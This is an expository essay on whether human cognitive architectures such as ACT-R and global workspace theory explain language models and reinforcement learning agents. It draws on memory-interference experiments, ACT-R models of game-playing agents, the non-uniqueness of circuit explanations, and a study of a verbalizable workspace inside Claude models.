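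In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can hold information that appears nowhere in its text. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked whether it was a particular number, using 200 separate runs for each of the ten numbers. If a model settles on a number before the question and answers honestly, the ten proportions of "yes" answers must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they almost always answered "no".

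A version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, an apparent pass, but its total rose to 2.18 when the numbers ran from 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when they ran from 1 to 20. With ten numbers, it answered "yes" to 7 in about 61% of runs and to 6 in 20%. If GPT-4o had settled on a number, it should have chosen the same one in nearly every run, because a network that processes the same text should arrive at almost the same internal state each time.

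Another of their tests is less convincing. GPT-4o had to choose an object in secret and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. Forgetting the object can't have been the main difficulty, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when Huang and colleagues named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of objects by weight, size and so on.

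In a third test, a model had to choose four secret numbers and then follow instructions to shuffle and discard them. If it kept track, the last number left would match one it had set aside. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 4 of 150 trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, succeeded in all 150. Huang and colleagues call the writing a bypass because the text holds the numbers. That is a fair description of the network alone, but the whole system does have a working memory, and an accurate architecture would place it in the text.

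*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) similarly describes the ordinary context window as a passive buffer and argues that engineers need to add mechanisms to manage its contents.

Models can also make human-like errors when everything they need is in the text. In the N-back task, people see a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. If N is 2 and the letters are r, k, t, r, the last r is not a match, but people may report one because r appeared three places earlier. Psychologists call a letter like the last r a lure. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the task to 15 language models. When N was 2, the median model wrongly reported a match for 79% of lures that were one place off, but for 4% of other non-matches.

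The model could have made these errors because its attention was too blurred to separate neighbouring positions, or because other letters interfered with its decision after it had found the right position. Gong tested both explanations by changing the network and measuring d′, which is 0 when a model can't tell matches from non-matches and rises as the model gets better at telling them apart.

Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised d′ by at most 0.05 at the median. Removing half the information about which letters stood in the other positions raised it by 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information had almost no effect. In the largest model, with N at 3, removing the interfering letters raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the 2.42 the model reached with N at 2 without intervention.

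The models' internal activity also contained the information needed to avoid the error. When N was 2 and a model responded incorrectly to a lure, a simple classifier reading that activity could still identify the lure in a median of 95% of cases.

Newell's list of either-or questions included whether people forget through decay or interference. Decay isn't a plausible cause of these models' errors in the N-back task, since the letters stay in the input. Gong's experiments give direct evidence of interference, but they don't show that human interference works through the same parts. Gong claims only that the result is consistent with interference accounts of human working memory.

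Interference can also affect models differently from people. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models on lists in which each of 46 categories kept changing its value, for example from "visual art: impressionism" to "visual art: baroque". After 300 values per category, the models could name the first value 25% of the time and the latest only 3%. Every model resisted interference better overall when asked for the first value. The difference was large in o1, which scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, but small in Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 178 and 170. People in comparable experiments usually resist interference better when asked for the latest value, though this depends on the details of the task.

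ACT-R's decay equation makes the latest value the easiest to recall. With the same illustrative settings as before, and time counted in items instead of seconds, the chance of recalling a value that appeared once falls from 71% after 10 items to less than 1% after 1,000. To reverse this, a modeller would have to make the decay rate negative, so that memories grew stronger with age.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) had already found old values interfering with the recall of new ones, and suggested measuring a model's working memory capacity by how well it resists this interference. Chattaraj and Raj's results make a single capacity less plausible, because the models' scores for first and latest values correlated at only 0.21.

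### Which human mechanisms carry over

ACT-R's account of the hippie in the park has some support in language models. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of facts sharing an element affects how uncertain models are when they recall one of them, just as it affects people's recall. Attention weights add up to one, so facts might compete for attention in a network much as they compete for activation in ACT-R. But Gong's experiments are a reason for caution, because competition for attention also looked like a good explanation of the N-back errors.

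A defender of cognitive architectures can accept that ACT-R as a whole fails to explain AI systems and still argue that the individual mechanisms that pass testing do. So far, the evidence supports some of its mechanisms much better than others.

| Human mechanism | Systems tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other items interfere with the use of a remembered one | 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families | Good, including changes inside the networks |
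| Recalling an item brings back its context and so its neighbours | GPT-2, Pythia and several models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Mixed: attention resembles CMR, but recall often favours only the next item |
| Sharing an element makes facts harder to recall | Language models | In their outputs |
| Older memories fade | 39 models given changing values | Against, since first values survived better than latest ones |
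| Working memory holds only a few items | Nine models on memory tasks | Against, unless someone adds the limit |
| A mind can hold an unstated choice | 17 models from 2024 and 2025 | Mostly against, when the choice is not in writing |

The interventions on memory all used fairly small models whose internals anyone can inspect, so the results may not hold for the largest systems now in use. When a mechanism from ACT-R or Soar also appears in a neural network, it loses some of the support it had in the original architecture, where it had to work with all the other mechanisms. If a network has interference but no decay, researchers need to find out which mechanisms interference works with in that network.

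Another reply is that similar problems produce similar solutions, an argument that some researchers also make for a global workspace. Ji-An and colleagues point out that human-like drift in CMR is the best policy when storing and retrieving memories is unreliable. Someone who can't recall the next word may still recall one near it. But a network with lossless access to its text has less need for this fallback, so the same reasoning could predict the strict order that Bajaj and colleagues found. The sceptic also relies on this reasoning, so the disagreement is about which problems people and networks share.

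Researchers can also use the tools of cognitive science without its theories of people. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes studying language models at Marr's three levels. Its methods include working out what solution a system's problem calls for and mapping which items the system treats as similar. Such tools can be useful. In Gong's study, a task designed for people helped locate a fault inside a network. A sceptic can accept this but would add that tests designed for people mostly look for what people do. McCoy and colleagues compared shifts of 12 and 13 because they had considered what is common on the internet, and a psychologist studying human memory would have had little reason to make that comparison.

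## Whether matching an AI system's behaviour is enough

Researchers can build an ACT-R model of a machine's choices without first settling which mechanisms people and networks share. Starting in 2018, Sterling Somers, Konstantinos Mitsopoulos, Christian Lebiere and Robert Thomson built such models of deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They wanted to explain the agents' decisions in terms that a human player would use. Their work is probably the most direct attempt so far to explain AI systems with an architecture made to model people.

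### An agent that never went around

In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture* (2018), Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues began with a small task in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent controls a unit that has to reach a beacon. An orange beacon is worth more than a green one, and the unit gets the reward for whichever it touches first. The agent learned to click on the most valuable beacon in view. This works unless the green beacon is on the direct path to the orange one, in which case the unit touches it first and gets the smaller reward. A competent player would steer around the green beacon, but the agent never did.

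The agent may not have registered that the green beacon was in the way, or it may have registered the beacon but not learned how to go around it. It would behave the same in both cases, so the researchers also used the network's internal activity.

ACT-R's memory started with up to ten examples of each of four situations. Each example held a description of the situation, the action an expert would choose, and 256 numbers recording the activity of one layer of the network at that moment. In a new situation, the ACT-R model retrieved the example with the most similar activity and predicted that the agent would take the action stored with it. The model then stored the new situation with that action, so it could learn pairings that no expert would have supplied.

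| Beacons in view | What the agent did | How often the model predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Green only | Clicked green | Over 99% |
| Orange only | Clicked orange | About 89% |
| Both, with a clear path to orange | Clicked orange | 49% |
| Both, with green in the way | Clicked orange | 36% |

The model predicted 70% of the agent's actions overall, while the rule "it clicks on the most valuable beacon" predicts all of them. But the model's mistakes were informative. It predicted a detour in 64% of cases where the green beacon was in the way and in 51% of cases where the path was clear. The model confused the two situations because the network's activity was so similar in both, and a separate analysis also grouped them together. Somers and colleagues conclude that the agent had no concept of blocking.

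The evidence for this conclusion comes from the network's activity, and a model that fit the agent's clicks perfectly would not have provided it. The conclusion also depends on which layer the researchers examined. They chose one that selects the type of action, partly because they wanted a layer that didn't depend on position, while another part of the network selects where to click. Whether one beacon blocks the way to another depends on position, so the agent might have represented it elsewhere in the network.

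### Blending and salience

Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, changed the method in two ways. They stored the actions the agent had actually taken, and they predicted its next action from a blend of all the stored examples instead of only the closest one. Blending is part of ACT-R and central to instance-based learning, a theory that people make decisions by recalling similar situations and how they turned out.

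The blended value is the V that makes the sum of Pᵢ × Sim(V, vᵢ)² as small as possible. Here vᵢ is the value stored in example i, Sim measures how far V is from it, and Pᵢ is the probability of retrieving that example. When the values are numbers and similarity falls steadily with the difference between them, V is simply a weighted average:

V = P₁v₁ + P₂v₂ + … + Pₙvₙ

The weights depend on how well each example matches the present situation:

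Pᵢ = exp(Mᵢ / τ) / (exp(M₁ / τ) + … + exp(Mₙ / τ))

The match score Mᵢ is 0 for a perfect match and falls further below 0 as the features differ more. A smaller τ gives more weight to the closest examples.

The group later used a game in which an agent must reach a goal guarded by a predator and can lure the predator away by waiting for a turn at the right distance. Suppose the memory holds just two examples from this game, one in which the agent waited (1) and one in which it moved (0). The predator is now 3 squares away and the goal 4. For simplicity, each square of difference lowers the match score by 1, and τ is 1.

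| Example | Squares to predator | Squares to goal | Waited? | Match score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 1 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Second | 6 | 5 | 0 | −4 | 0.12 |

The blended value is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0 = 0.88, so the model predicts an 88% probability that the agent will wait.

The salience of a feature is its influence on this result. It is the derivative of the blended value, which is the rate at which V changes as the feature changes. Cranford, Somers and colleagues, in *Cognitive Salience of Features in Cyber-attacker Decision Making*, give a formula that amounts to

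S = c × the sum of Pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄) × vᵢ

where rᵢ is the rate at which the situation becomes more similar to example i as the feature increases, r̄ is the weighted average of these rates, and c is the mismatch penalty divided by τ, which is 1 here.

If the predator moves further away, the situation becomes less like the first example (r = −1) and more like the second (r = +1). The weighted average of the rates is −0.76, so the salience of the predator's distance is 0.88 × (−1 + 0.76) × 1, or about −0.21, which means that a more distant predator makes waiting less likely. The distance to the goal has a salience of 0, because increasing it brings the situation closer to both examples at the same rate. The goal is at the same distance in both examples, so they contain no information about its effect, and the zero doesn't show that the agent ignores the goal.

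In StarCraft II, the 2019 model worked from 20 examples and displayed its prediction next to the salience of each feature. When the green beacon was in the way, the model correctly predicted that the agent would click on the orange one. The presence of the orange beacon had the most influence, the green beacon had a small negative salience, and "blocking" had a larger negative one. The display also gave no sign of a detour, and Somers and colleagues take it to show that the agent had not formed the concept of blocking. But if the agent lacked the concept, blocking should have had no influence, and the agent clicked on the orange beacon whether or not anything was in the way. The negative salience of blocking presumably reflects the ACT-R model's small memory more than it reflects the agent.

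The method did better on a simulated module that loads a drone with supplies for a lost hiker. The researchers had deliberately made the module faulty, so that it always loaded food and a radio and never loaded water, whatever the hiker needed. They stored the results for all 16 combinations of needs in the model's memory, then used the model to predict what the module would load for a hiker who needed only food and first aid. The model estimated 1 for food, 1 for the radio, 0 for water and 0.68 for first aid. The hiker's needs had almost no influence on the first three estimates, but the need for first aid did influence the fourth. An operator who saw only that the module had loaded no water wouldn't have noticed the fault, since this hiker didn't need any. Salience revealed it without access to the module's internals, though it helped that the memory contained every possible case.

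The third example was a drone that had learned to fly to the hiker and drop a package. It was in front of a row of trees with one safe gap. The researchers were surprised to find that the trees were highly salient and the gap was not. They suggest that the drone avoids danger instead of looking for safety. This may be right, but they thought of it after seeing the result and didn't test it. The model also blended the numbers that stood for 15 possible movements and got 6.8, which they rounded to 7, the movement through the gap. When numbers are only labels, however, averaging the labels of two good movements may give the label of a bad one.

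The drone simulator came from COGLE (COmmon Ground Learning and Explanation). According to Mark Stefik's website, COGLE was part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

### Modelling the player as well as the machine

In *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2020) applied the method to both people and machines, using the game with the predator. They recorded 500 games played by a network and 500 played by an expert human. They supplied the human games themselves. They loaded each set into its own ACT-R model, using 80% of the data to build the model and the rest to test it.

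The models predicted about 85% of the network's moves and about 75% of the human's. Mitsopoulos and colleagues warn that these figures aren't particularly informative, because going left and then down often leads to the same place as going down and then left. They therefore also let the models play. The network reached the goal in every game, the human in 98% of games, and each of the two models in 94%.

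The network and the human both used the trick of waiting, but the human tended to walk straight towards the predator beforehand, while the network moved to a position diagonal to it. In an example from the network's model, the angle to the goal most influenced the move just before the wait, and the distance to the predator had far more influence on the wait itself.

The group's main claim is that such models give people and machines common ground. Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues argue in *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* (2021) that modelling people and machines with the same mechanisms makes it possible to identify where their decisions diverge and to explain the machine in terms people understand. The 2020 paper suggests that a program with both models could anticipate when an agent is about to surprise its user and offer an explanation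 then.

This could be useful, but the two models share these mechanisms because the researchers built them in, which doesn't show that the person and the network share them. The papers from 2018, 2019 and 2020 also don't test whether the explanations helped any users, so they don't show whether the common ground works as communication.

Some of the group have since concentrated on modelling people. In *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind* (Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues, 2024), an ACT-R model predicts an individual player's decisions in a search-and-rescue task in Minecraft. After each decision, the researchers replace the model's choice and its outcome with the player's, so the next prediction draws on what that player has experienced. AI teammates can use the predictions to decide when to step in. Other researchers build cognitive models of the person reading an explanation, to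 predict what they will conclude from it.

Some work on machines continues. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to energy-based models, which score how well possible answers fit a problem. The theory's default settings come from studies of human behaviour.

### How much of ACT-R the models used

A good fit between ACT-R and an agent is limited evidence that the agent's memory works like a person's, because the group used little of ACT-R to model the agents. Cranford and colleagues report that the earlier work left out the equations for recency and frequency because there was no reason to expect an agent's memory to decay. Lebiere and colleagues do include decay when they model people. The 2020 models used only ACT-R's declarative memory module.

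This leaves a method of predicting an action from similar cases. XAITK's *Cognitive Models for Common Ground Modeling*, a page from a software toolkit for explainable AI, describes the model as "k-Nearest Neighbor", a standard machine-learning method of this kind, with added terms for cognitive effects. Blending also resembles attention, a standard part of neural networks. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) calls it "exactly like" the way attention retrieves information, and notes that the idea appeared first in cognitive science. If such different systems can share this formula, it is little help in telling which of them has a human-like memory.

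The fit of 85% therefore shows mainly that the network tends to act similarly in situations that are similar in eight features: the angles and distances to the goal and the predator, and the distances to the four walls. This is informative because the network received only an image of the grid, not the angles. But most competent players would probably pass the same test. The 2020 paper also doesn't compare ACT-R with a decision tree or an ordinary nearest-neighbour method using the same features, so the result doesn't show whether the parts that came from psychology improved the predictions.

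Cranford and colleagues apply salience to a model of how people choose computers to attack in a security game. They say that it may reveal how people weigh the features if the model accurately reflects human decision-making. Anyone who applies salience to a model of a network has to make the same assumption about the network's decision-making, and a record of the network's moves isn't enough to establish it.

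### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Even a perfect fit would leave this problem, for a reason John Anderson gave in 1978. Psychologists were arguing about whether people imagine a scene using something like a picture or something like a set of sentences, and Anderson argued that behaviour could not settle the question. A theory of mental representation predicts nothing until someone adds the processes that use the representation. If a theory with pictures predicts the data, a theory with sentences can often make the same predictions with processes that compensate for the difference in representation.

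The argument also applies to memory. Suppose one program gives each fact a strength of 10, lowers it by 1 every second until it reaches 0, and recalls the fact while any strength is left. Another program records the time at which it receives the fact, never changes that record, and recalls the fact if fewer than 10 seconds have passed when someone asks for it. Both programs recall the fact for the same length of time, although only the first stores a strength that falls.

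| Seconds since noon | Strength in the first program | Note in the second program | Does each recall the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12:00:00 | Both do |
| 9 | 1 | 12:00:00 | Both do |
| 12 | 0 | 12:00:00 | Neither does |

A model with a fading memory would fit both programs perfectly, but nothing fades in the second one.

Salience can go wrong in a similar way. The predator in the 2020 game guards the goal, so a nearby predator often means a nearby goal. Suppose that in the earlier calculation the goal had been 4 squares away in the first example and 8 in the second, and is now 5 squares away. The distances to the predator and to the goal would have the same salience, about −0.04. Either an agent that watched only the predator or one that watched only the goal could have produced these two examples, and the model would explain both agents the same way.

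A longer record would help, because the predator eventually strays from the goal and the two agents then act differently. More behaviour can therefore rule out some mechanisms, but it can't separate the two memory programs, since they agree at every delay. Anderson allowed that physiological evidence might decide such cases for people, and the equivalent for a network is to examine its internal workings.

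### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether looking inside a system leads to a single explanation of how it works. They trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A system can do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it can check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and answer 1 if either check succeeds. Both procedures give the same answers, but only the first works out whether both inputs are 1.

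The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every part of it. They found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR without mistakes when everything else is removed. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as simple logical steps, or more than 45,000 interpretations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with a procedure and searching the network for places that could carry its steps. They tested each candidate by changing the activity there, as Geiger's group did with the network that adds three numbers. They tried two procedures, and each could be located in the network in ways that passed the test perfectly, 159 in total.

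Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of these explanations describe the same procedure and differ only in where they place it, which matters less to someone who wants to know what the procedure is. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not arise in larger systems, but say someone would have to show why it disappears.

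*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) finds another weakness in the same kind of test. To say that a network carries a certain quantity, researchers need a map that translates the network's activity into that quantity. They usually assume that a linear map, which computes the quantity as a weighted sum of the activity, is enough. The paper argues that the test becomes "vacuous" if researchers allow any map. Non-linear maps could score over 80% even on untrained networks with random settings.

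A map can do the computation that a network is supposed to do, as a made-up example shows. The network has to multiply two numbers and add a third, and one of its early layers just stores the three numbers. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network should output 5. A researcher guesses that this early layer already holds the product of the first two numbers. A sufficiently complicated map can take the stored 1 and 2, multiply them and output 2. To change the product to 20, it can replace the stored 1 and 2 with 4 and 5. The later layers then output 4 × 5 + 3 = 23, as the researcher would expect if the guess were right, even though the early layer only stored numbers and the map did the multiplying.

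### Restrictions on what counts as a match

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the trick with the product, because no weighted sum of two numbers always equals their product. But a linear map would miss anything the network might store in a more complicated form. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. One partial remedy is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and count only how much higher the trained network scores.

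Another restriction is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that needing one more neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. They think a stricter form of causal abstraction is more promising. It would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, either by including it or by showing that leaving it out makes no difference. They also recommend testing an explanation by several independent standards, as neuroscientists do, instead of by a single score.

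Their results also suggest that requiring an explanation to cover several tasks rules out some alternatives, a restriction that suits cognitive architectures. When they trained a network of fixed size to compute several logical functions at once, the number of valid explanations fell as the number of functions rose to four, and then changed little. Newell made a similar point about people when he argued for one theory of many tasks. An architecture that has to use the same memory for every task leaves researchers less freedom to reinterpret the network each time.

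Researchers can also decide that they don't need a unique explanation. Each of the 159 mappings correctly predicts the effect of changing the network at the places it maps, so an engineer who only wants to control the output could use any of them. Méloux and colleagues call this a pragmatic position, and note that physicists already use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different entities but predict the same results. But the engineer still wouldn't know which procedure the network follows.

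### What can be concluded from a good fit

A close match supports predictions about situations like those in the record, but predictions about rare events are less reliable. The network in the predator game never failed in 500 test games, while its ACT-R model failed in 6% of them, so studying the model's failures would not show when the network is likely to fail.

Comparing the human's behaviour with the network's depends less on whether the theory is correct. Their recorded paths show that they approached the predator differently, whether or not either has a memory like ACT-R's. To claim that people in general differ from the network in this way, the researchers would need to test players other than themselves.

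An ACT-R model can also help people talk about a system, because it describes decisions in terms of predators and distances instead of 512 units in a layer. However, the modeller chooses these terms, and the model can only represent the influence of the features they include. If the network responds to something else, such as a pattern in the corner of the image, its effect will appear in the model as the effect of whichever included features correlate with it.

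To show that the agent depends on a feature, researchers would have to change only that feature, which is easy in a simulated game. In the first worked example, moving the predator from 3 squares away to 4 should lower the chance of waiting from 88% to 50%. If the agent still waits nearly every time, the model is wrong about this decision, even if it fits the record well. If the chance falls to about 50%, the researchers have learned what the agent responds to, but not how it stores or retrieves information.

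To claim that a network uses ACT-R's memory mechanism, researchers would also need evidence from inside the network. They would have to specify in advance which kinds of mapping between ACT-R and the network they will accept, and find stored examples that the network retrieves by similarity. Finally, they would have to show that deleting one of these examples changes the agent's choice by as much as ACT-R's blending equation predicts, and that the agent uses the same memory when it plays a different game.

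## What must be found inside: the global workspace in language models

The fullest test of this kind for global workspace theory so far is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. They argue that something like a workspace developed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training, although nobody designed it. They repeated key tests on a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, and a larger one, Opus 4.5.

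According to global workspace theory, people can report what is in their workspace, call it to mind on purpose, reason with it and use it for many tasks, while most of the brain's processing happens outside the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues searched the model for representations using only the first property, availability for report, as their criterion. They then tested whether the same representations had the other properties, which the search did not guarantee.

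Global workspace theory is also a theory of consciousness. Anthropic acknowledges in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, that the results do not settle whether the model has any subjective experience.

### How the lens turns internal states into words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token it has an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix, W_U, turns the state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a high score makes that token likely to come next. States in the middle layers are harder to interpret because the network has no such matrix for them. Gurnee and colleagues built one for each layer in three steps and called the result the Jacobian lens.

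1. They take the state h at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how a very small change to it would alter the final layer's state, both at that position and at every later one. For very small changes the effect is proportional to the change, so a matrix can describe it. This matrix is the Jacobian.
2. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts: J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.
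3. They multiply a state by the averaged matrix and treat the result as the network treats its own final state: lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h)).

Here norm rescales the state, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest proportions are the readout, a short list of words that the state tends to make the model output, now or later.

The average is meant to separate what a pattern of activity stands for from what the model does with it in one prompt. Suppose that strengthening one pattern raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 in every prompt, and that of "eight" by 0.9 in the one prompt in a hundred that asks about legs. The averages are 0.2 and 0.009, so the lens labels the pattern "spider".

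An older method, the tuned lens, fits a map from each layer to the model's final output. On a prompt that leads to the answer "red" by way of the planet Mars, the tuned lens shows "red" from the early middle layers on, while the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens also leaves researchers less freedom than the maps that can find almost anything in an untrained network, because it uses the same matrix for every prompt and nobody adjusts that matrix to the concept under test.

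The lens gives each token its own pattern. There are more tokens than there are numbers in a state, so an unrestricted mixture of the patterns could reproduce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states made by adding together a few patterns, usually no more than 25, with no negative amounts. They can then split any actual state into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

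To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each concept's pattern a state contains, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

### Five tests

To test report, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer", and when they swapped in "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". The method partly guarantees this result, because the lens selects patterns for their effect on the output. Another version of the test is more informative. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it, and strengthened the pattern for "lightning" while it read this message. The model named lightning when it came to identify the thought, but not earlier in its reply.

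To test deliberate control, Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the readout contained "orange". The mention of citrus fruits alone might have caused this, since they found that mentioning a concept could bring it into the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Their arithmetic version is more convincing because the readout contained numbers that weren't in the instruction. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven".

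The model was much worse at keeping concepts out. In a test with 40 concepts, it was told to write a sentence without thinking about a given concept, but the concept still reached the top five words of the readout in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials and "damn" in 82%, while neither ever appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The model may have been registering its own lapse, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that the lapse caused these words. The instruction alone might have caused them.

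The third test concerns reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Spider" appeared in the readout at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swapping the unstated step produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

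Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to check whether swapping "spider" changed the answer only because its pattern contains a trace of "eight". Swapping the unspoken step took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed the 8. In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers, matching the order of the calculation.

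These swaps show that the J-space matters, but the rest of the internal state might matter just as much. The researchers therefore built concept representations without the lens, by averaging the model's states on prompts about each concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each representation into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time.

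| Task | Share of the representation inside the J-space | Success when swapping that part | Success when swapping the remainder | The same, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step reasoning | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

A swap succeeded in the naming task if the swapped-in item was among the model's five most likely outputs, and in the reasoning task if the matching answer ranked first. The remainder had some effect on reasoning, but lost most of it when the researchers stopped it from changing the J-space (last column). The small part inside the J-space therefore accounted for most of the effect.

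To test flexible use, the researchers replaced the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" in prompts that asked for different facts. The same swap changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. This is the sort of evidence an architecture needs, because one representation served several tasks. But across the full experiment, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose patterns were only weakly present before the swap. The model may do arithmetic with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the workspace in a form the lens doesn't detect.

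In the fifth test, the researchers checked whether the model could do some tasks without the J-space, as the theory predicts for automatic tasks. They gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, and its example of an author who wrote in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Results were similar across eight passages.

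Line length gave an even clearer contrast. The model has to keep track of length to break lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout while it did this. When the model was asked for the length of one line, numbers appeared and it answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every position, except those that matched the words the model was about to output. When they did this across enough layers, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The removal hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice exam questions, but it made summaries, translations and sonnets worse than those of the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because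 the text then held what the J-space would have held.

It is less clear that "automatic" explains which tasks survive the removal of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an automatic task for a language model could be defined as one that doesn't need the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass it true by definition. They count simple factual recall among the tasks that bypass the J-space, yet removing it badly damaged performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They admit that they can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

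### Layers, capacity and broadcast

Global workspace theory also makes claims about how a mind is organised. In Sonnet 4.5, readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they contain words that describe the topic or the current step of a problem, and after that they mostly show the next output token. Gurnee and colleagues compare these three groups of layers to the senses, the workspace and the control of movement.

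The J-space contains about 25 active patterns at a time and accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's internal states. These patterns represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". With an 80-word list from a single category, nearly every word appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any point across all the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list changed from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared after a single colour.

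To test for broadcast, the researchers measured how strongly other parts of the network respond to J-space patterns. Information can pass to later layers at the same position in the text, or to later positions through attention. For the first route, they found that in the workspace layers, the parts that process each position separately amplified J-space patterns roughly ten times as strongly as random ones. Anthropic also reports that far more parts of the network read from and write to these patterns than ordinary ones, about a hundred times as many in some places.

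On the second route, Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of attention heads that copy J-space patterns especially faithfully. Disabling the top 1% of heads by this measure cut the rate at which the model reported a planted thought from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. Disabling the top heads changed the model's next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, so these heads matter much more for some tasks than for ordinary text.

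### What the researchers leave open

The lens has one pattern per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" shows up only in pieces, and other concepts may not show up at all. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the network relates the three. The researchers couldn't make sense of some readouts, and they drew the boundary between the workspace and the final layers after examining the data.

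The largest gap in the research is how information gets into the J-space. The same fact may be inside or outside it depending on the question, which suggests something like attention in people, but the research hasn't identified the mechanism. It also doesn't show whether small models have a workspace or when one appears during training, though the model studied already had one before the training that turned it into an assistant.

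Gurnee and colleagues describe several ways a language model's workspace differs from the brain's. In the brain, loops between regions keep the contents of the workspace active. A language model passes information forward through a fixed number of layers, and can continue processing beyond them only by writing text and reading it back. Its workspace doesn't have to keep earlier contents active, because attention can retrieve them.

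The J-space also consists of patterns that stand for words, whereas people can hold a picture or a planned movement in mind. The J-space may take this form because the model can act only by producing tokens. If so, models that generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace, a prediction that others could test.

### What two neuroscientists find missing

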